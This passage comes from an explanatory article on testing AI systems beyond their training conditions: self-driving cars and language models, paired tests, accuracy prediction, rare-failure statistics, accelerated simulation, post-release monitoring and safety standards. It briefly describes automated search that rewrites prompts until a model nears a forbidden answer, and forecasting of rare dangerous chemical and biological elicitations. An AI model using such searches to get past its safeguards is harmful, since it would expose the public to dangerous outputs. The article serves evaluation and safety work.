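If damage raises the error by 20% and makes 10% of the outputs unusable, the score is 1.2 × 1.1 = 1.32. The penalty for unusable outputs is mild. A model that produced no path in half the cases would be unfit to drive a car, but it would score only 1.5 if its other paths were unaffected. The test also uses recorded drives, so it can't show whether the car would recover from a bad path.

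### Naturally shifted data

Artificial fog is only as realistic as the program that draws it. The alternative is to test the system on real inputs from a new city, season or group of users. Passing on a large enough sample is direct evidence that the system works there. A failure is harder to interpret than one caused by artificial fog, because a new city changes the signs, the light and drivers' habits all at once.

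A random sample of real driving reflects ordinary roads but contains few dangerous moments for testing, while a collection of dangerous moments gives a distorted picture of the overall failure rate. Qian, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems*, select cases from a very large study of everyday driving, aiming to match real conditions and also cover the rare high-risk ones.

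Real data also needs labels, which are slow and expensive to make, so several methods try to predict a model's accuracy from unlabelled inputs. One sets a confidence threshold using familiar, labelled data. Suppose a model is right on 90% of familiar images. The tester finds the confidence score that 90% of those images score above, then counts how many new images score above it. If 72% do, the predicted accuracy is 72%. Another method measures how often different models agree, assuming that accurate models will usually agree.

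*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten such methods on 29 datasets, using 1,444 trained models. It scored each method on how well it ranked the models in the right order, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance. These are the results for the two methods above on six of the datasets.

| Dataset | What differs from the training data | Confidence threshold | Agreement between models |
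|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Artificial damage to small photographs | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| ImageNet-V2 | Newly collected photographs | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Amazon | Reviews by different people | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| iWildCam | Wildlife cameras in new places | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Camelyon17 | Tissue images from new hospitals | 0.30 | −0.64 |
| CheXpert | X-rays from a patient group on which models do badly | 0.05 | −0.53 |

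A negative figure means the method tended to rank the better models lower. The methods did well on artificial damage and some natural shifts, but failed badly on other natural shifts. Yu and colleagues suggest that shortcuts are a major cause. A model that has learned to associate blond hair with women can be confidently wrong about a blond man, so its confidence does not reveal the error. The problem did not appear when Yu and colleagues tested groups without such misleading links.

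These methods are therefore least reliable where a developer most needs them. A perfect ranking doesn't guarantee accurate predictions, since a method could overestimate every model by 20 points and still rank them correctly. None of the 29 datasets involves driving and only two involve text, so the results are only a rough guide for self-driving systems and language models. The methods may help developers decide which inputs to label first, but developers still need the labels.

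### Paired tests and their margins of error

Paired tests such as Fail2Drive change only one thing at a time, so they give better evidence of cause than a new city does.

Suppose a model attempts 100 pairs. It passes both versions of 60 pairs and fails both versions of 15. It passes only the familiar version of 20 pairs and only the changed version of 5. Its score falls from 80% to 65%, so the drop is 15 points. The pairs with matching results don't contribute to this difference. With b = 20, c = 5 and n = 100, the standard error is:

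√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(25 − 2.25) / 100, or about 4.8 points

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 6 to 24 points. The model is very likely worse on the changed versions, but the drop could be small or severe. If the tester had used 100 familiar cases and 100 unrelated changed cases, the same two scores would have given a wider interval, from about 3 to 27 points.

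This calculation assumes that the pairs are independent, which is often false. Suppose the 100 pairs consist of ten variants of each of ten templates, and results within a template have a correlation of 0.5. The variance then grows by a factor of 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.5 = 5.5, so the 100 pairs carry about as much information as 18 independent ones. The interval widens to between −7 and 37 points, which includes a drop of zero. Adding variants would hardly help, because even an unlimited number from ten templates at this correlation could not carry more information than 20 independent pairs. A hundred templates with one variant each would be far better.

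A result of "no significant drop" needs the same care. If the model had passed only the familiar version of five pairs and only the changed version of another five, the measured drop would be zero, but the confidence interval would still include a drop of about 6 points.

Erasing an object from a photograph can also distort a test, because the model may react to traces of the editing. Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, control for this. They erase an object, such as a remote control, but leave the things that usually accompany it. They then ask the model whether the erased object is in the picture and, as a control, whether an absent object unrelated to the scene is there. The difference between the two error rates, which they call the model's reliance, measures how much it depends on the surroundings.

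They use this to predict errors in a new setting before running the model there:

predicted error = error on familiar questions + reliance × share of new questions on which the cue misleads

Suppose model A has 10% error on familiar questions and a reliance of 40 points, while model B has 15% error and a reliance of 10 points. If the surroundings mislead on 5% of the new questions, the predicted error is 12% for A and 15.5% for B, so A is the better choice. If they mislead on 80%, the predicted error is 42% for A and 23% for B.

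In tests on two new image collections, the model chosen this way had an error of 18.8%, compared with 30.4% for the model chosen by error on familiar questions. The method did not help on a third collection, COCO, although Mohammad and Younis had predicted that it would. It also requires someone to name the cue in advance. Reliance on one cue is a poor guide to reliance on another, so a model that passes a test for misleading surroundings may still fail one for misleading text. The same design could work for driving. Testers could remove a warning sign from one copy of a roadworks scene and an irrelevant sign from the other.

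### Automated search and generated scenarios

People can think of only so many changes to test, so developers also use software to search for failures. For a language model, the software may rewrite a prompt repeatedly, keeping the versions that bring the model closer to a forbidden answer. For a self-driving car, it may adjust the movements of other vehicles in a simulator until the car crashes.

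A failure found by searching for one proves that the weakness exists, but the input that caused it may never occur in use. In driving, the search may also produce a crash that no driver could have avoided. Testers can check for this by seeing whether a planner that knows where everything is can avoid the crash, as in Fail2Drive. If a search finds nothing, the system may be robust, or the search may not have covered the inputs that make it fail. For example, a program that only rewrites text prompts won't reveal that a model fails on misleading images.

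Language models can also propose new driving scenes. In *Generating Out-Of-Distribution Scenarios Using Language Models*, Aasi, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o build a tree of possible events, where each path from root to tip describes one scene. A second language model suggested more scenes, and GPT-4o added branches for those that didn't fit the existing tree. Another model then turned the descriptions into weather, objects and movements in the CARLA simulator.

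Before that last step, Aasi and colleagues removed every branch that CARLA had no objects to represent. This seriously limits a test of unfamiliar situations, because the strangest scenes are the most likely to be removed. They measured unfamiliarity by comparing the scenes' text descriptions with descriptions of ordinary city traffic. A scene can be unusual by that measure and still be common in a particular car's training data. Their examples include dense fog and a pedestrian who crosses suddenly, which many developers will have already covered. Generated scenes are therefore most useful as suggestions for engineers, and a high pass rate on them doesn't show how often a car would fail on real roads.

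### How many clean trials are enough?

For dangerous failures, a developer usually wants to show that the rate is very low, and a test with no failures at all can seem reassuring. If a system fails with probability p on each independent trial, it has a probability of (1 − p)ⁿ of passing n trials in a row. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this equal to 5%:

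(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

If a model answers 3,000 test prompts without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is 1 in 1,000. At that rate, a million similar prompts a day would produce 1,000 failures a day.

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, applied the same reasoning to road deaths. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so the probability of getting through a mile without one was R = 1 − 0.0000000109. To show with confidence C that a self-driving fleet is at least this safe, the fleet has to drive n miles without a death, where:

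C = 1 − Rⁿ, so n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

With C = 0.95, this gives ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999999891), or about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. A single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles, because the 3 in the rule above becomes 4.7.

Measuring the death rate takes more driving than showing that it is below a limit. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a fleet would need to record (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths to estimate the rate to within 20%. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars. Injuries and crashes are much more common, so a few million miles without one would be enough to compare their rates with the human rates.

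Fleets have grown since Kalra and Paddock published these figures in 2016. At the two million miles a week that Waymo was driving in late 2025, 275 million miles would take a little over two and a half years. But Waymo drives these miles with passengers, after release. The software also changes during that time, and strictly speaking each new version needs its own record. Earlier miles don't fully carry over, because an update can introduce new failures. Waymo's August 2025 release, for example, led its cars to pass stopped school buses.

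The calculation also assumes that the test resembles actual use. Miles driven without a failure in Phoenix don't set a limit on the failure rate in a Boston winter. The 3,000 prompts have to be a random sample of what people will ask, and if they are variants of a few templates, they provide much less evidence than 3,000 independent prompts would.

### Forecasting rare failures in language models

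In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure how likely each prompt is to produce a given bad behaviour, which they call the prompt's elicitation probability. This gives more information than counting failures, which treats a prompt that nearly produced a bad answer the same as one that never would. They can calculate the probability of a particular sentence from the model's token probabilities, or sample many answers to the same prompt and count how many show the behaviour.

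They then study how the most dangerous prompts become more dangerous as the number of prompts grows. Each probability p becomes a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which is higher for riskier prompts. If S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ, extreme-value theory suggests that for the highest scores:

ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

This is a straight line, so they fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to rarer prompts.

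Suppose the riskiest 1 prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has moved a third of the way to zero, from −6 to −4. If it moves another third of the remaining distance with each further tenfold increase in prompts, the riskiest 1 in 10,000 would have a probability of about 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or 0.2%, and the riskiest 1 in 100,000 about 1.7%. A test of 1,000 prompts with one answer each would probably have shown nothing wrong.

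Jones and colleagues tested their forecasting method by prompting Claude models for dangerous information about chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Over a wider range of test sizes, the figure was 72%. Their method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates matter more than overestimates here because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

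A forecast that may be off by a factor of ten is imprecise, but it is still useful when the alternative is a test with no failures that can't show the failure rate is below 1 in 300. The forecasts work because the later prompts come from the same source as the test prompts. Jones and colleagues did not study distribution shift, and they point out that attackers adapt to the model and users find new applications. Their method therefore helps with rare failures that few prompts trigger, but it can't predict what happens when people start sending a different kind of prompt. Their forecasts also covered at most three orders of magnitude, and a popular model receives far more prompts than that range includes.

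### Accelerated simulation for driving

The closest method for cars is importance sampling, which makes dangerous events more common in a simulator and then corrects for their increased frequency. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) explains that the method weights each simulated event by its natural probability divided by its probability in the simulator.

Suppose another vehicle cuts in dangerously in 1 of every 100,000 encounters on real roads, and the simulator raises this to 1 in 10. Each dangerous cut-in then has a weight of 1/10,000. Out of 10,000 simulated encounters, about 1,000 will be dangerous cut-ins. If the self-driving car crashes in 50 of them and in no other encounters, the estimated crash rate is 50 × (1/10,000) / 10,000, or one crash per two million encounters. An ordinary simulation would need about 100 million encounters to produce 50 crashes.

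The correction becomes unreliable when the simulator alters many moves in one drive. The drive's weight is the product of the weights of all its altered moves, so a few drives can end up with nearly all the weight. *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* notes that this limits many methods to short scenes with few road users. *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (Feng, Yan and colleagues, 2021) gets around the problem by having most simulated vehicles behave naturally nearly all the time, while only one or a few make a hostile move at a critical moment. This is reasonable because most fatal crashes involve only one or two vehicles. The method cut the amount of simulated driving needed by several orders of magnitude.

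Feng and colleagues describe the resulting crash rates as unbiased, meaning that they match what the natural simulation would eventually have produced, but they don't necessarily match crash rates on real roads. The natural simulation drew on recordings of highway driving in Michigan in daylight and on dry surfaces, and each simulated vehicle chose its moves independently of the others. It therefore contains no snow, and police cars in it would never coordinate a rolling road block. If an event can't happen in the natural simulation, the method can't estimate how often it causes a crash, however many miles it simulates. NSF's *Researchers leverage AI to accelerate driverless vehicle testing* describes related work at the University of Michigan that mainly varied road layouts and moving objects, and mentions weather as a possible extension.

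Accelerated simulation and the language-model forecasts both make it much easier to study rare events from a known distribution, but neither identifies events missing from that distribution.

### Monitoring after release

Only use after release is certain to test a system on the inputs it will encounter in practice. It also exposes the public to the system's failures, so companies usually release a system first in a small area or to a small share of users.

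Waymo received roughly one school-bus citation per 1.2 million miles. At that rate, a 200,000-mile road test of the faulty software would have had only about a 15% chance of producing even one citation. The whole fleet drove 2 million miles every week, so Waymo received citations regularly.

A large fleet can also check a repair quickly. By the rule of three, 3.6 million miles without a citation would show with 95% confidence that the citation rate had fallen, and the fleet drives that far in less than two weeks. Showing that the rate had fallen to a tenth of its old level would take about 18 weeks. These figures assume that schools are open and that somebody reports every violation, so two weeks without a citation during the July school holidays would not show that the repair had worked.

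Developers never hear about many language-model errors, because a user who believes a wrong answer has no reason to complain. To find these errors, developers can have people or other models check a random sample of conversations. If a failure happens in 1 conversation in 1,000, a sample of 3,000 will contain three cases on average, but about 5% of such samples will contain none. The check also fails if the reviewing model shares the weakness it is looking for.

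Near misses can give an earlier warning than failures. For cars, these include sudden braking and a person stepping in. For language models, Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability among real prompts and forecasting how much longer the model can run at low risk. Using real prompts avoids some of the problems of testing before release, but a sudden change in what users ask could still make the forecast wrong.

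Engineers can turn each failure found after release into a permanent test for later versions. Once they have used that failure to fix the system, passing the test shows that the fix still works but says little about other unfamiliar situations.

### What standards and laws require

ISO 21448, published in 2022, is one of the two main standards vehicle engineers have for this kind of testing. This international standard covers hazards that arise when every part works as designed but the design isn't good enough, as when a detector misses an unusual obstacle. It sorts scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Manufacturers have to test the known hazardous scenarios, look for unknown ones through methods such as road driving and varied simulation, and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. They also have to keep watching for new hazards after release. Manufacturers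 set and justify their own targets, so the standard doesn't require a specific number of miles.

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for its intended use. The standard lists many hazards that the argument must address and calls for independent assessment, but it doesn't prescribe particular tests or pass marks. It also calls for measurements that would reveal a false assumption in the argument. If a company assumed in its safety case that its cars stay stopped for school buses, it would have to count the times they don't. Such measurements are a good way to find unknown failures, though they depend on the company choosing the right things to count. The standard is voluntary unless a regulator or a contract makes it binding.

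The rules for the largest AI developers focus on severe harm. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them with standardised, up-to-date methods, including documented adversarial testing, and to track and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for assessing catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of those assessments and describe outside evaluators' role in them. They generally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident.

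Neither law sets a maximum drop in accuracy on unfamiliar inputs or requires paired tests, and neither would usually apply to a model that gives a wrong answer to a slightly altered puzzle. For catastrophic harm, trials without failures are of limited use because the acceptable failure rate is far lower than any practical number of prompts could confirm. It makes more sense to test whether a model can cause the harm at all, and whether its safeguards hold when skilled people try to break them.
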